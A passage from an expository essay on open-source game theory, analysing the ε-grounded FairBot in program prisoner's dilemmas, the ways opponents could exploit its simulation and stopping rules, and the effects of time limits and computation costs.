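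The players don't have to agree on ε. Oesterheld's note states that if player 1 uses ε₁ and player 2 uses ε₂, both between 0 and 2/3 and at least one above 0, then the two programs form a Nash equilibrium and both cooperate. They halt because each pair of consecutive runs contains one run of each program, and the chain gets past both with probability (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). This is less than 1 if either ε is positive, so the probability of getting past *n* pairs falls towards zero as *n* grows. The run that ends the chain cooperates, and the runs before it copy that move. The calculation of what an opponent can earn used only the ε of the program it faces, so it applies to each player separately.

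One player could therefore choose ε = 0.05 and the other ε = 0.3 without discussing it. One could even submit the naive simulator (ε = 0) and rely on the other to end the chain, but if both do that, the simulations never stop.

### Other payoffs

The bound of 2/3 belongs to the standard payoffs. For a general prisoner's dilemma, let *R* be each player's payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The payoffs satisfy *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. DefectBot gets *T* with probability ε and *P* otherwise, so it does no better than a cooperator if ε*T* + (1 − ε)*P* ≤ *R*, or

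ε ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

The standard payoffs give (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), which is 2/3 again. With these payoffs, the condition also covers opponents that randomise, because defecting adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the other player does. The expected payoff is therefore linear in *d*, so no value between 0 and 1 can be better than both endpoints.

In other prisoner's dilemmas the line can bend. The opponent's real move and its simulated move are separate random choices, so an opponent that defects now and then will sometimes defect in the game after cooperating in the simulation, and sometimes the reverse. The first case gains it *T* − *R* and the second loses it *R* − *S*. The second case matters only if the FairBot actually simulates, which it does with probability 1 − ε. For an opponent that defects very rarely, the two cases are about equally common and a double defection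 hardly ever happens. Defecting occasionally therefore doesn't pay only if *T* − *R* ≤ (1 − ε)(*R* − *S*), or

ε ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

This condition is stricter than the one for DefectBot when *T* + *S* is greater than *R* + *P*. Otherwise, the DefectBot condition is enough.

For example, if *T* rises from 4 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the DefectBot condition allows ε up to 1/2, but the second condition allows only up to 1/3. With ε = 0.4, DefectBot earns 2.6, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation, but an opponent that defects one time in six earns about 3.02, which is enough to break the equilibrium. If *T* were 7, no value of ε would work, because two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than they get from mutual cooperation.

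### Three opponents

The results below show how the ε-grounded FairBot does against three simple programs, with the standard payoffs and ε = 0.05. The third program, here called Contrarian, runs its opponent with Contrarian's own code as input and plays the opposite of the action returned.

| Opponent | FairBot cooperates | Opponent cooperates | FairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
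| DefectBot | 5% | never | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| CooperateBot | always | always | 3 | 3 |
| Contrarian | 51.3% | 48.7% | 1.95 | 2.05 |

Against DefectBot, the FairBot cooperates outright one time in twenty and gets 0 instead of 1 when it does. On average, it loses 0.05 and DefectBot gains 0.15. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations take longer. With ε = 0.01, the FairBot gets 0.99 and DefectBot gets 1.03. DefectBot also earned 1.15 against the hierarchy with equal weights, but the ε-grounded FairBot has no top level to exploit, so no opponent can get more than 3 on average against it.

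Both players do well in the game against CooperateBot, but the FairBot's author could have got a payoff of 4 by submitting DefectBot. Filan calls this "pretty sad". Oesterheld isn't sure how sad it is, because that depends on which opponents the program is likely to meet. If most of them are things that nobody designed for a strategic purpose, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it, cooperating with them is a waste. But a program that copies its opponent's move can't make exceptions for unconditional cooperators, because its simulation shows only that the opponent cooperates, not whether the opponent would still have cooperated if the program had defected.

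Contrarian is an odder case. No pair of fixed actions is consistent for a program that copies and one that reverses, but with random stopping there is a consistent pair of probabilities. Let *c* be the probability that the FairBot cooperates. Contrarian then cooperates with probability 1 − *c*, and the FairBot's rule gives

*c* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *c*), so *c* = 1/(2 − ε),

which is about 0.513.

This number comes from the chain of calls. Contrarian never stops on its own, so every chain ends in a FairBot run that cooperates. Each Contrarian above that run reverses the action, and each FairBot copies it. The real program therefore cooperates if the chain contains an even number of Contrarians and defects otherwise. With a small ε, even and odd numbers are almost equally likely. Contrarian earns 2.05, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating.

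### Why the opponent can't single out the real game

F_k loses to TopLevelDefector because the opponent receives different code in the simulation than in the game. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, the opponent receives the same code in the game and in every simulation, so it must defect with the same probability in all of them. A version of TopLevelDefector that defects against the ε-grounded FairBot and cooperates with everyone else will also defect in the simulation, so it will earn 1.15, the same as DefectBot.

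*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes the same problem with the tester, the program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot. An exploiter can defeat the test without recognising CooperateBot's text. The exploiter in the post runs the other program with an empty input in place of an opponent. CooperateBot never looks at its input, so it cooperates, and the exploiter copies it. A program that tries to run its opponent crashes, and the exploiter then defects. The post concludes that patching this trick wouldn't help, because an opponent can distinguish any test against such a naive program from the real game.

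The opponent also must not be able to predict the random draw. One time in twenty, the real FairBot cooperates whatever the opponent does, and an opponent that defected only on those occasions would earn more than 3. But FairBot makes its draw while it runs, after both players have submitted their code, so reading the code doesn't reveal the result.

The opponent may learn how many simulations lie below it, as long as it can't work out how many lie above. Cooper and colleagues rely on this in a more general program, which calculates at the start how many levels of simulation it will use. The programs it simulates can find out their own time step, which is the number of levels below them, but not whether anything is simulating them. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, where the players never know if they are in the last one.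 An opponent can also read the number of levels below it from the number in F_k, but if it knows which *k* the player submitted, it can work out how many lie above too.

### Putting the counter back

A small change to the ε-grounded FairBot is enough to bring the exploit back. Suppose its author adds a number *n* that goes up by one with each simulation, perhaps to keep a log of how deep the calls go:

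```
CountingFairBot_n(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent on the code of CountingFairBot_(n+1)
               and play whatever action comes back
```

The player submits CountingFairBot_0. Two copies still halt with probability 1 and still cooperate, by the same arguments as before, since the number has no effect on the draws or on the copying. But an opponent can read it:

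```
CounterReader(opponent):
    if the opponent is CountingFairBot_0: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

In the actual game, CounterReader receives CountingFairBot_0 and defects. CountingFairBot_0 either cooperates outright or runs CounterReader on CountingFairBot_1, gets "cooperate" back and copies it. Both branches lead CountingFairBot_0 to cooperate, so CounterReader earns 4 and CountingFairBot_0 gets 0 whatever the value of ε. Random stopping still ends the regress, but mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

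Starting the counter at a random number reduces the gain from the exploit but doesn't remove it. Suppose the player starts it at any number from 0 to 99 with equal probability, and ε is 0.05. An opponent that defects only when it reads 37 gains 1 if the player started there, which has probability 0.01. If the player started at 36, the opponent reads 37 in the simulation and defects. With probability 0.95 the program then copies the defection, and the opponent loses 3. On average the opponent gains 0.01 and loses 0.0285. But the opponent never reads 0 in a simulation, because the counter only goes up, so an opponent that defects only when it reads 0 gains 0.01 on average and loses nothing.

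## How can an opponent exploit the stopping rule?

The ε-grounded FairBot limits every opponent to an average of at most 3 points per game, but only if four conditions hold. The opponent must be unable to tell the actual game from a simulation, and must not know the result of the FairBot's random draw. The rules must not reward a program for running forever. The FairBot must simulate the game it is really playing, because an opponent can recognise a test case used in its place. In the cases below, where one of these conditions fails, the opponent gains between 0.05 and 1 point per game, and the player it exploits loses at least three times as much.

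### Telling the actual game from a simulation

Suppose the opponent defects with probability d_R in the real game and with probability d_S when the FairBot simulates it. The earlier payoff formula used a single probability, *d*, for both, because the opponent couldn't tell them apart. With two probabilities, the opponent's expected payoff becomes

3(1 − (1 − ε)d_S) + d_R = 3 + d_R − 3(1 − ε)d_S.

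The opponent therefore earns more than 3 whenever

d_R > 3(1 − ε)d_S.

For ε = 0.05, the factor 3(1 − ε) is 2.85. An opponent that can always tell a simulation from the real game, as CounterReader could from the visible counter, earns 4 by cooperating in every simulation and defecting in the real game.

An opponent can gain even if it can't tell for certain whether it is in the real game or a simulation. Suppose its program checks for some clue while it runs, defects if it finds the clue and cooperates otherwise. Then d_R and d_S are the probabilities of finding the clue in the real game and in a simulation. The opponent gains by defecting on the clue if the clue is more than 2.85 times as likely in the real game as in a simulation.

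Free memory could be such a clue, because every program waiting for a simulation to finish uses some. Suppose the opponent finds plenty of free memory in 60% of real games and 15% of simulations. The clue is then four times as likely in the real game, so defecting whenever it appears earns the opponent 3 + 0.6 − 2.85 × 0.15, or about 3.17, while the FairBot's player gets 1.34. If the opponent found plenty of free memory in 30% of simulations instead, the clue would be only twice as likely in the real game, and defecting whenever it appeared would lower the opponent's payoff to about 2.75.

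Two clues can be worth using together even if neither is worth using alone. Suppose the computer's clock gives a second clue, independent of the first and also present in 60% of real games and 30% of simulations. The opponent then finds both clues in 36% of real games and 9% of simulations. If it defects only when it finds both, it earns about 3.10. A detector that is equally reliable in games and simulations has to be right more than about 74% of the time to be worth using. One that is right 80% of the time adds 0.23 to the opponent's payoff.

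Choosing a different ε doesn't help much. A smaller ε raises the factor, but never as far as 3. A larger ε lowers it to 2.1 at ε = 0.3 and to 1 at ε = 2/3, where even the faintest clue would be worth acting on. Higher stakes protect better. If cooperating gave the other player 10 instead of 3, a clue would have to be 9.5 times as likely in the real game as in a simulation at ε = 0.05.

The most direct clue is the call stack, the computer's record of which runs are waiting for results from which others. It shows how many levels of simulation lie above a program, which the opponent must not learn. Cooper and colleagues describe an extension of the FairBot by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) in which the programs consult a shared random device. The device reads the call stack depth of whichever program consults it and uses this to make all the programs stop at the same depth. This is harmless if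 only the device can read the depth. A player's program that could also read it would defect at depth zero and cooperate at every other depth.

A limit on computing steps can reveal the same thing. A comment under *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes giving each program a fixed number of steps, called gas, and having it pass a share to any program it simulates. Every chain of simulations would then end. But if programs can read how much gas they have, a program that starts with the full amount can detect that no other program is simulating it.

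The FairBot's author can only partly prevent an opponent from detecting that it is being simulated. The FairBot passes on its own code unchanged, so the opponent can't tell from its input whether it is in a simulation. But the machine controls the memory, the clock, the call stack and any budget, so only whoever runs the game can make them look the same in a simulation as in the real game.

### Predicting the random draw

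Anyone who reads the FairBot's code can see the value of ε. This doesn't help the opponent, whose payoff is still at most 3. Knowing the result of the draw does help. Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that calculates a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. An opponent that knows the seed can calculate the draw in advance:

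```
DrawReader(opponent):
    calculate the draw that the FairBot makes in the actual game
    if the draw is below ε: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

One time in twenty, the FairBot cooperates outright and DrawReader defects, which earns DrawReader 4. The rest of the time, the FairBot simulates DrawReader. The simulated DrawReader calculates the same draw, which isn't below ε, so it cooperates, and the FairBot cooperates too. DrawReader averages 3 + ε, or 3.05, and the FairBot averages 2.85.

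DrawReader can't gain more than ε from this information alone. When the draw is at least ε, the simulated DrawReader has the same information as the real one, so it would also defect if the real one did. Defecting would then gain 1 and lose 3. A smaller ε therefore makes a predictable draw less harmful.

DrawReader profits because its simulated copy reads the draw from the actual game. Suppose instead that every run of the opponent, real or simulated, receives a fresh number that is below ε one time in twenty, and that in the actual game this number is the FairBot's own draw. An opponent that defects on numbers below ε then also defects in one simulation out of twenty. Its payoff is 3 + 0.05 − 2.85 × 0.05, or about 2.91, which is less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

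This is why the programs that Cooper and colleagues design can safely share their random numbers. Each program receives the same sequence and can tell from it whether the others are about to stop. Before a program simulates another, it removes one or more numbers from the start of the sequence, and the remaining sequence is just as random as the original. A simulated program is therefore as likely as a real one to get a low first number, so an opponent that defects whenever the first number is low is also likely to defect in simulations.

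Sharing a seed carelessly is far more dangerous. Suppose the organisers of a tournament publish a seed to make results repeatable, and start a separate generator from it for each player's program. In the actual game, the opponent's program draws the first number in the sequence. In the simulation, the FairBot has already used the first number for its own draw, so the simulated opponent draws the second. Because the seed is public, the opponent can recognise the first number and tell which run is real. If it defects when it draws that number and cooperates otherwise, it will earn 4 in every game. Keeping the seed secret from both the players and their programs prevents this, and it stops DrawReader too.

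Cooper and colleagues point out that even a secret seed leaves a small gap, because its length is finite. In a scheme they consider, each player puts a random string of *k* bits into their program, and the programs combine the strings into a shared seed that no single player can influence. Only 2^*k* seeds are possible, so the number of draws before the first one below ε has a maximum. Simulated programs always have fewer draws left than the program that runs them. A program with the maximum number left can therefore conclude that it is in the actual game, and defect safely.

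If only one seed leads to the maximum, this exploit gains 1 point with probability 1/2^*k*, which is about 0.001 for 10 bits and 5 × 10^-20 for 64 bits. The opponent also has to find the maximum by trying the possible seeds, which is easy for 10 bits but takes an enormous amount of computation for 64. Cooper and colleagues hope that this makes the exploit impractical for large *k*, but leave the details to future work.

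### Running forever on purpose

Running forever gains an opponent nothing if the rules count it as defecting, but other rules can make it profitable. Suppose the organisers abandon any game that takes too long and start it again, until both programs finish. The following program takes advantage of this:

```
Staller(opponent):
    with probability 0.01: defect
    otherwise: run forever
```

Staller always defects in the games that finish. The FairBot finishes if it cooperates outright (probability 0.05) or runs a simulation in which Staller defects (probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095). It therefore cooperates in about 84% of finished games. Across all finished games, Staller earns 3.52 on average and the FairBot earns 0.16.

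The stopping rule makes this possible. The FairBot can finish without an answer from Staller only by cooperating outright, so discarding the unfinished games leaves mostly those in which it cooperated. Getting one finished game takes about 1,700 attempts, though that may not matter to Staller's author. If the organisers counted running forever as defecting, Staller would score 1.15, the same as DefectBot.

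The convention that Cooper and colleagues use, under which only programs that halt count as alternatives, excludes Staller but creates a different loophole. A program can remove its opponent's alternatives from the comparison by running forever in response to them:

```
Bully(opponent):
    run the opponent on Bully's code
    if the opponent cooperates: defect
    otherwise: run forever
```

Suppose player 1 submits Bully and player 2 submits CooperateBot. Player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 would normally switch to DefectBot, which always earns at least 1. But Bully runs forever against DefectBot, so DefectBot doesn't count as an alternative, and neither does any other program that might defect against Bully. Every remaining alternative always cooperates with Bully and gets 0, so CooperateBot is a best response to Bully under this definition, and the pair is an equilibrium.

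The same trick would support every combination of actions in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program has an assigned action, which it plays outright with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent, plays its own assigned action if the opponent plays its assigned action too, and runs forever if the opponent deviates. Two such programs halt with probability 1 and play as assigned. Any deviation might lead to an endless run, so no deviation counts. Every combination would then be an equilibrium, and the concept would no longer narrow down how to play.

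To prevent this when they consider simulation-based programs in general, Cooper and colleagues require programs to halt "output independently". A group of programs meets this condition if two things are true:

- The programs halt against each other with probability 1.
- They still do so if someone replaces one of them with any program that halts, with probability 1, on every input on which the original did.

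Bully and CooperateBot fail the second part of the condition. CooperateBot and DefectBot both halt on every input, but Bully halts against CooperateBot and runs forever against DefectBot. The condition allows a program to run forever because its opponent does, but not because its opponent chose the wrong action.

Without output-independent halting, players would no longer be guaranteed their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this payoff is 1, since DefectBot guarantees it. With the condition, switching to a program that guarantees the minimax payoff always counts as an alternative, so no equilibrium can give a player less. Cooper and colleagues also need the condition to prove that simulation can't support certain equilibria, because programs like Bully could otherwise enforce them.

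Cooper and colleagues prove that their generalised versions of the FairBot halt output independently. Two copies of the original FairBot do so because each makes at most one call, which runs the opponent on the FairBot's own code. Any permitted replacement halts on that code, so the call returns an action, and the FairBot copies it, whatever it is.

An opponent could also try to make the FairBot run forever. In Cooper and colleagues' model, a program that simulates another also supplies its random numbers. An opponent could supply a sequence with no number below ε, so that the simulated FairBot never stops on its own. If the opponent does this every time the FairBot simulates it, neither program finishes. The theorem on when the generalised programs halt against other kinds of opponents therefore excludes opponents that supply sequences with no chance of occurring naturally.

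*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem more simply, by assuming a fixed set of permitted programs in which every program halts against every other and against a copy of itself. The set always includes the programs that play a constant action, so it can't include Bully, which doesn't halt against DefectBot. The halting requirement also excludes the naive simulator. The definition requires each pair of programs to produce a single definite action, so as it stands it doesn't fit the ε-grounded FairBot either, whose action can be random and which halts only with probability 1. Duclaux and colleagues give the danger of endless recursion as their reason for concentrating on programs that use proofs.

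### Recognising a test

The FairBot needs a stopping rule only because it runs the opponent on its own code. Running the opponent on a simpler program would avoid the regress. *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, the announcement of a forum contest, gave as its sample entry a version of the tester, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot. The announcement adds that the entry checks only how the opponent plays against one particular program that always cooperates.

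An opponent that recognises the test and defects only in the actual game has a d_S of 0 and a d_R of 1, the same values as an opponent with a perfect clue. It could also run forever during the test, so the tester would get no answer.

Testing with DefectBot instead carries a smaller risk. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes PrudentBot, a proof-based program designed to exploit opponents that cooperate with everyone. It checks whether its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and defects if so. An opponent can pass this check by defecting against DefectBot and cooperating with all other programs. PrudentBot then cooperates and gets 3, although it could have defected and got 4. Filan objects that PrudentBot's author wants to know what the opponent would do if PrudentBot itself defected, and the opponent's treatment of a different program doesn't settle that.

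*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to get around the problem by editing the opponent's code. The post calls an opponent "nice" if it won't try to exploit a program that it believes will cooperate. Its NiceProbeInspector, here shortened to Inspector, looks for this property:

```
Inspector(opponent):
    make a copy of the opponent's code
    replace every simulation in the copy with "cooperate"
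    if the edited copy can no longer defect: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

The reasoning is that a nice program defects only when a simulation returns "defect", so it can't defect if every simulation returns "cooperate". This works for the ε-grounded FairBot. After the edit, the FairBot cooperates both in the probability-ε case and otherwise, so Inspector can approve it without running nested simulations.

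But an opponent can use the edit to hide that it will defect. The post describes an opponent that runs Inspector on DefectBot's code, then cooperates if Inspector cooperates and defects if it doesn't. Inspector's edit replaces that simulation with "cooperate", so the edited program cooperates and Inspector approves the opponent. In the actual game, the simulation runs and Inspector defects against DefectBot, so the opponent defects. Inspector still cooperates, which gives the opponent 4 and Inspector 0.

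The post's fix is to replace only the calls in which the opponent simulates Inspector's response to the opponent itself. Inspector then leaves the call that involves DefectBot alone, can't rule out that the opponent will defect, and correctly rejects it. Inspector also fills in its own code as the opponent's input, so an instruction such as "if the other program is DefectBot, cooperate" no longer affects the result. This fix requires restrictions on how people may write programs, because an author could otherwise give the other program's code a second name and call it under that name, and the edit would miss the call.

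Even if all of this works, Inspector doesn't cooperate with a copy of itself. Inspector never simulates its opponent, so the edit has nothing to replace, the analysis is inconclusive, and both copies defect and get 1. One could extend the edit to inspections too. But if Inspector replaced the result of every inspection with "cooperate", an opponent could rewrite Inspector's code so that it always defects, inspect that version, and defect in response to the result.

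The other problem arises with opponents that aren't designed to exploit Inspector. The post's example is BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if the time runs out. Inspector classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates, because the edited version contains no slow simulation. In the actual game, BudgetBot has to simulate Inspector's whole analysis. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and Inspector gets 0. The FairBot can have the same problem with BudgetBot, so the problem isn't specific to code editing.

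Oesterheld mentions that replacing calls would be more straightforward if programs could run each other's code but not read it. They could then learn about each other only through calls, and a simulator could replace the result of each call with a chosen action. The simulator would not need to search the code for disguised calls, but Inspector would be unable to analyze the edited program.

Test programs can even reintroduce the text comparisons that simulation was meant to replace. Cooper and colleagues give the example of running a FairBot on a test program that examines the text of its input. Suppose the test program cooperates only if that text contains no extra spaces. The FairBot usually copies the test program's action, which reveals whether the FairBot's own code contains an extra space. Cooper and colleagues exclude programs that run such tests from their definition of simulation-based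 programs.

FairBot simulates its opponent playing against FairBot's actual code, so the opponent has no test to recognise. This requires nested simulations, and FairBot loses slightly to DefectBot. Inspector avoids both problems, but two Inspectors get only 1 each, while two FairBots get 3 each.

The payoffs below are for the standard game with ε = 0.05. Without the exploit, two cooperating players would get 3 each.

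| Assumption | Exploit | Exploiter's payoff | Other player's payoff | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual game looks like a simulation | Defect only on a clue to the actual game | 4 with a perfect clue, 3.17 with the free-memory clue | 0 or 1.34 | Make code, memory, clock and budget look the same in both, and hide the call stack |
| The opponent can't predict the draw | Defect only when the FairBot will cooperate outright | 3.05 | 2.85 | Keep the seed secret from players and programs |
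| Running forever doesn't pay | Stall, and defect in the few games that finish | 3.52 | 0.16 | Count running forever as defecting |
| Halting doesn't depend on the opponent's action | Run forever unless the opponent cooperates, then defect | 4 (Bully) | 0 (CooperateBot) | Require output-independent halting |
| The simulation uses the program's own code | Cooperate in the test and defect in the game | 4 | 0 (the tester) | Run the opponent on the actual code and stop at random |

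## What do time limits and running costs do to the guarantee?

The proof that no opponent can average more than 3 against the ε-grounded FairBot assumes that simulations can run for as long as they need and cost nothing. Real computers have limited time and memory, and running them costs money.

### How long the simulations take

A chain between two copies reaches *n* simulations with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. Adding up these probabilities for every *n* from 1 upwards gives the mean number of simulations:

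(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + ... = (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.05, a chain has 19 simulations on average. Half of all chains end after 13 simulations or fewer, but a few are much longer. Each game has two chains, one for each player's move, so it takes 38 simulations on average. If the two chains run at the same time on separate machines, the longer one averages about 29 simulations.

The length of a chain of simulations also depends on the other player's ε. If one player uses 0.05 and the other 0.3, the chain averages between four and five simulations. If the player using 0.05 instead faces the naive simulator, which never stops on its own, the average rises to about 39. Opponents that don't simulate, such as DefectBot, cause no delay because the FairBot runs them at most once.

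A small ε makes for long chains, and a large one gives more away to DefectBot:

| ε | Mean number of simulations | Chance of reaching 100 | Average loss to DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | almost none | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 37% | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 90% | 0.001 |

Halving the loss against DefectBot roughly doubles the running time. The best ε depends on how many points each simulation deducts and how common DefectBots are. Suppose each simulation deducts 0.0001 points, one opponent in ten is a DefectBot, and the rest are FairBots with the same ε. The average loss per game is then about 0.1ε from playing DefectBots plus 0.00009/ε from running simulations, and the total is smallest at ε = 0.03.

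### Skipping the simulations

In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan calls this process a little wasteful. A program that searches for a proof of cooperation takes the same time whatever ε its opponent uses, while two FairBots with a small ε call each other for a long time without producing new information. Oesterheld largely agrees, but replies that a computer wouldn't have to run all the calls. A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could detect that two FairBots would call each other until one of them stops, and then draw the length of the chain at random directly.

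This takes a single random number *u* between 0 and 1. Rounding ln *u* / ln(1 − ε) down to a whole number gives a chain length with the right probabilities. For ε = 0.05 and *u* = 0.4, the length is 17. The computer then takes the base action of whichever program stops and applies the other programs' rules to it, one after another. FairBot's rule is to copy, and copying "cooperate" 17 times still gives "cooperate". The compiler can even skip the draw and output "cooperate".

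Filan suggests going further by looking for a proof first and simulating only if that fails. Oesterheld has in mind a more modest compiler that knows a few specific shortcuts, as ordinary compilers do. Such a compiler has to recognise the opponent's program, as CliqueBot does, but a failed match does less harm. If an extra space prevents the compiler from recognising the program, the programs run the simulations and reach the same result more slowly, whereas the same failure in CliqueBot would end cooperation.

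That is a good answer to the charge of waste, as long as slow programs are allowed to finish.

### What to play when time runs out

Suppose the FairBot stops waiting after one second:

```
TimedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent on TimedFairBot's code for up to one second
        if an action comes back: copy it
        if time runs out: play the default action
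```

If the default is to cooperate, two copies always cooperate, however long the chain. But the program has no defence against an opponent that takes its time:

```
SlowDefector(opponent):
    wait two seconds
    defect
```

TimedFairBot always stops the simulation before the defection, so it cooperates in every game. SlowDefector earns 4 and TimedFairBot gets 0. Waiting longer doesn't help if both programs have the same overall time limit. TimedFairBot must stop the simulation early enough to make its own move, so the opponent always has a little more time in the actual game than in the simulation.

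If the default is to defect, SlowDefector earns only 1.15, the same as DefectBot, but slow cooperators lose out instead. A program that waits two seconds and then cooperates gets 0.15 on average, while TimedFairBot gets 3.95. TimedFairBot's author didn't intend to exploit a harmless opponent but has no reason to regret doing so.

Two copies of TimedFairBot can also run out of time against each other. Suppose one second is enough for 100 nested simulations. If a chain runs longer, the outermost timer expires first because it started first, and the real program defects. For ε = 0.05, this happens to each player in about 0.6% of games, and both average 2.989 instead of 3. CooperateBot would get the full 3 against TimedFairBot because it answers at once, so the pair is no longer an exact equilibrium, although neither player can gain more than about 0.011 by switching.

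TimedFairBot could also cooperate after some timeouts and defect after others. If it cooperates after a fraction *r* of its timeouts, SlowDefector earns 1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*r*). For ε = 0.05, this is at most 3 if *r* is no more than about 0.65. With *r* = 0.5, SlowDefector earns 2.58 and the slow cooperator 1.58. The slow cooperator does much better than before, but its author would still gain 1 point by making it defect, since TimedFairBot can't distinguish between the two. I would choose defection as the default for unknown opponents and set a generous time limit.

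BudgetBot, the program with a one-second limit from *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, uses this default but has no ε. Two BudgetBots therefore always run out of time, and each gets 1. How often BudgetBot times out against the ε-grounded FairBot depends on the speed of the machine. If 100 simulations fit into one second, 50 of them are FairBot runs, and the probability that none of those 50 stops is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Each program then defects in 7% or 8% of games, and both average about 2.85. If 1,000 simulations fit, timeouts practically never happen.

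### Sharing out a computation budget

The gas proposal counts computing steps instead of clock time, which varies from one machine to another. Each program shares its steps with the programs it simulates. Suppose each player's program starts with 1,000,000 steps, and every simulation gets half the steps of the program running it. The first simulation gets 500,000 steps, the second 250,000, and the tenth fewer than 1,000. If a program needs at least 1,000 steps to do anything useful, the chain can't get past nine simulations. The programs always finish, without anyone having to choose an ε.

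But an opponent that can read its remaining gas can recognise the actual game, and hiding the meter isn't enough to prevent this. If programs can pass gas to other programs, they can use this to measure how much they have:

```
GasProber(opponent):
    give 90% of the remaining gas to a loop that needs 600,000 steps
    if the loop finishes: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

In the actual game the loop receives 900,000 steps and finishes, so GasProber defects. In a simulation the loop receives at most 450,000 steps and fails, so GasProber uses the gas it kept back to cooperate. It earns 4 against a program that copies the simulated move, whichever default that program uses. Passing on more than half of the gas doesn't solve the problem, because GasProber can use a longer loop.

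The organisers could draw each player's starting budget at random and keep it secret. This helps for the same reason as drawing *k* at random and has the same limitation. If the largest possible budget is known, an opponent can safely defect when it has that much. The organisers could instead give every run its own full budget, so that the amount of gas gives no information. The total is then unlimited, so the programs again need random stopping to end the chain.

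### When every simulation has a price

Even without a time limit, running simulations may reduce a player's payoff. Suppose a player loses *c* points for each simulation in the chain that determines their move. Two FairBots with ε = 0.05 then get 3 − 19*c* each on average. CooperateBot also gets the FairBot to cooperate every time, but it doesn't simulate anything, so it gets 3. CooperateBot is therefore the better reply whenever *c* is above 0, and two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium.

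The first switch hurts neither player, since the remaining FairBot still gets its 3 and now runs at most one simulation. But once a player expects to face CooperateBot, the best reply is DefectBot, which earns 4. The best reply to DefectBot is another DefectBot, so the players are back to earning 1 each.

In practice, a few defectors from outside would make simulation worthwhile. If each simulation lowers a program's payoff by 0.001, CooperateBot does better than FairBot by 0.019 when the opponent is a FairBot, but worse by about 0.95 when the opponent is DefectBot. FairBot is therefore the better choice if more than about 2% of opponents are DefectBots. Alice faced the same trade-off in the one-sided trust game, where checking was worthwhile only because Bobble sometimes defected.

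Proof-based programs have a way to keep most of their cooperation without defectors from outside. Suppose each layer of reasoning about what the opponent can prove or will do costs a small amount δ. CooperateBot pays nothing, proof-based FairBot pays δ, and PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, pays 2δ. Before these costs, the row program's payoffs are:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Cost |
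|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | δ |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2δ |

Suppose both players choose at random among the three programs. CooperateBot's running cost is δ lower than FairBot's, but it scores 3 less whenever it meets PrudentBot, so the two do equally well if PrudentBot's probability is δ/3. PrudentBot's running cost is δ higher than FairBot's, but it scores 1 more whenever it meets CooperateBot, so these two do equally well if CooperateBot's probability is δ. FairBot's probability is the remaining 1 − 4δ/3.

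For δ = 0.03, the players choose FairBot 96% of the time, CooperateBot 3% and PrudentBot 1%. All three programs earn 2.97 on average, the same as a FairBot earns against another FairBot after the deduction for reasoning. DefectBot would earn only 1.09. CooperateBot avoids the deduction by not checking its opponent, but PrudentBot exploits it just often enough to cancel that gain. No other program of this proof-based type does better, because none can match PrudentBot's results with a deduction as small as FairBot's.

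Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. In simulated populations where successful programs multiply, small disturbances make the proportions drift away from the cooperative mix. When δ is small, the population usually goes through a long cycle. FairBots dominate most of the time, CooperateBots slowly spread, PrudentBots multiply by exploiting the CooperateBots, and then FairBots take over again.

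The argument doesn't carry over directly to programs that simulate, partly because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance. A simulating PrudentBot might cooperate outright with probability 0.05, and otherwise run its opponent once against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperates in that test, PrudentBot defects. If not, it does what the FairBot does. A FairBot cooperates in 5% of these tests, and PrudentBot then defects against it as it would against a CooperateBot. This error can occur at every PrudentBot in the chain, and every FairBot copies the result, so the two programs cooperate in only about two thirds of games. Running the test three times and defecting only if the opponent cooperates each time raises this to over 99%, but requires more simulations.

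The more serious difficulty is that programs in a program game can read each other's text:

```
DisguisedCooperator(opponent):
    if the opponent is DefectBot: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

This program passes PrudentBot's test without simulating or proving anything. If programs are charged only for simulations and proofs, it earns 3 against each of the three programs in the mix, while they earn 2.97, so the mix is no longer an equilibrium. PrudentBot could test its opponents with a reworded DefectBot, but the result would then depend on which programs recognise each other's wording. Charging for simulation favours the text comparison that simulation was supposed to replace. Two CliqueBots simulate nothing, so they get 3 each and are still in equilibrium.

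### What happened when people ran such programs

Alex Mennen ran an early tournament of this kind on the forum LessWrong in 2013, with the rules set out in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*. Each of the 21 programs entered played one game against each of the others. A program that hadn't answered after ten seconds counted as having neither cooperated nor defected.

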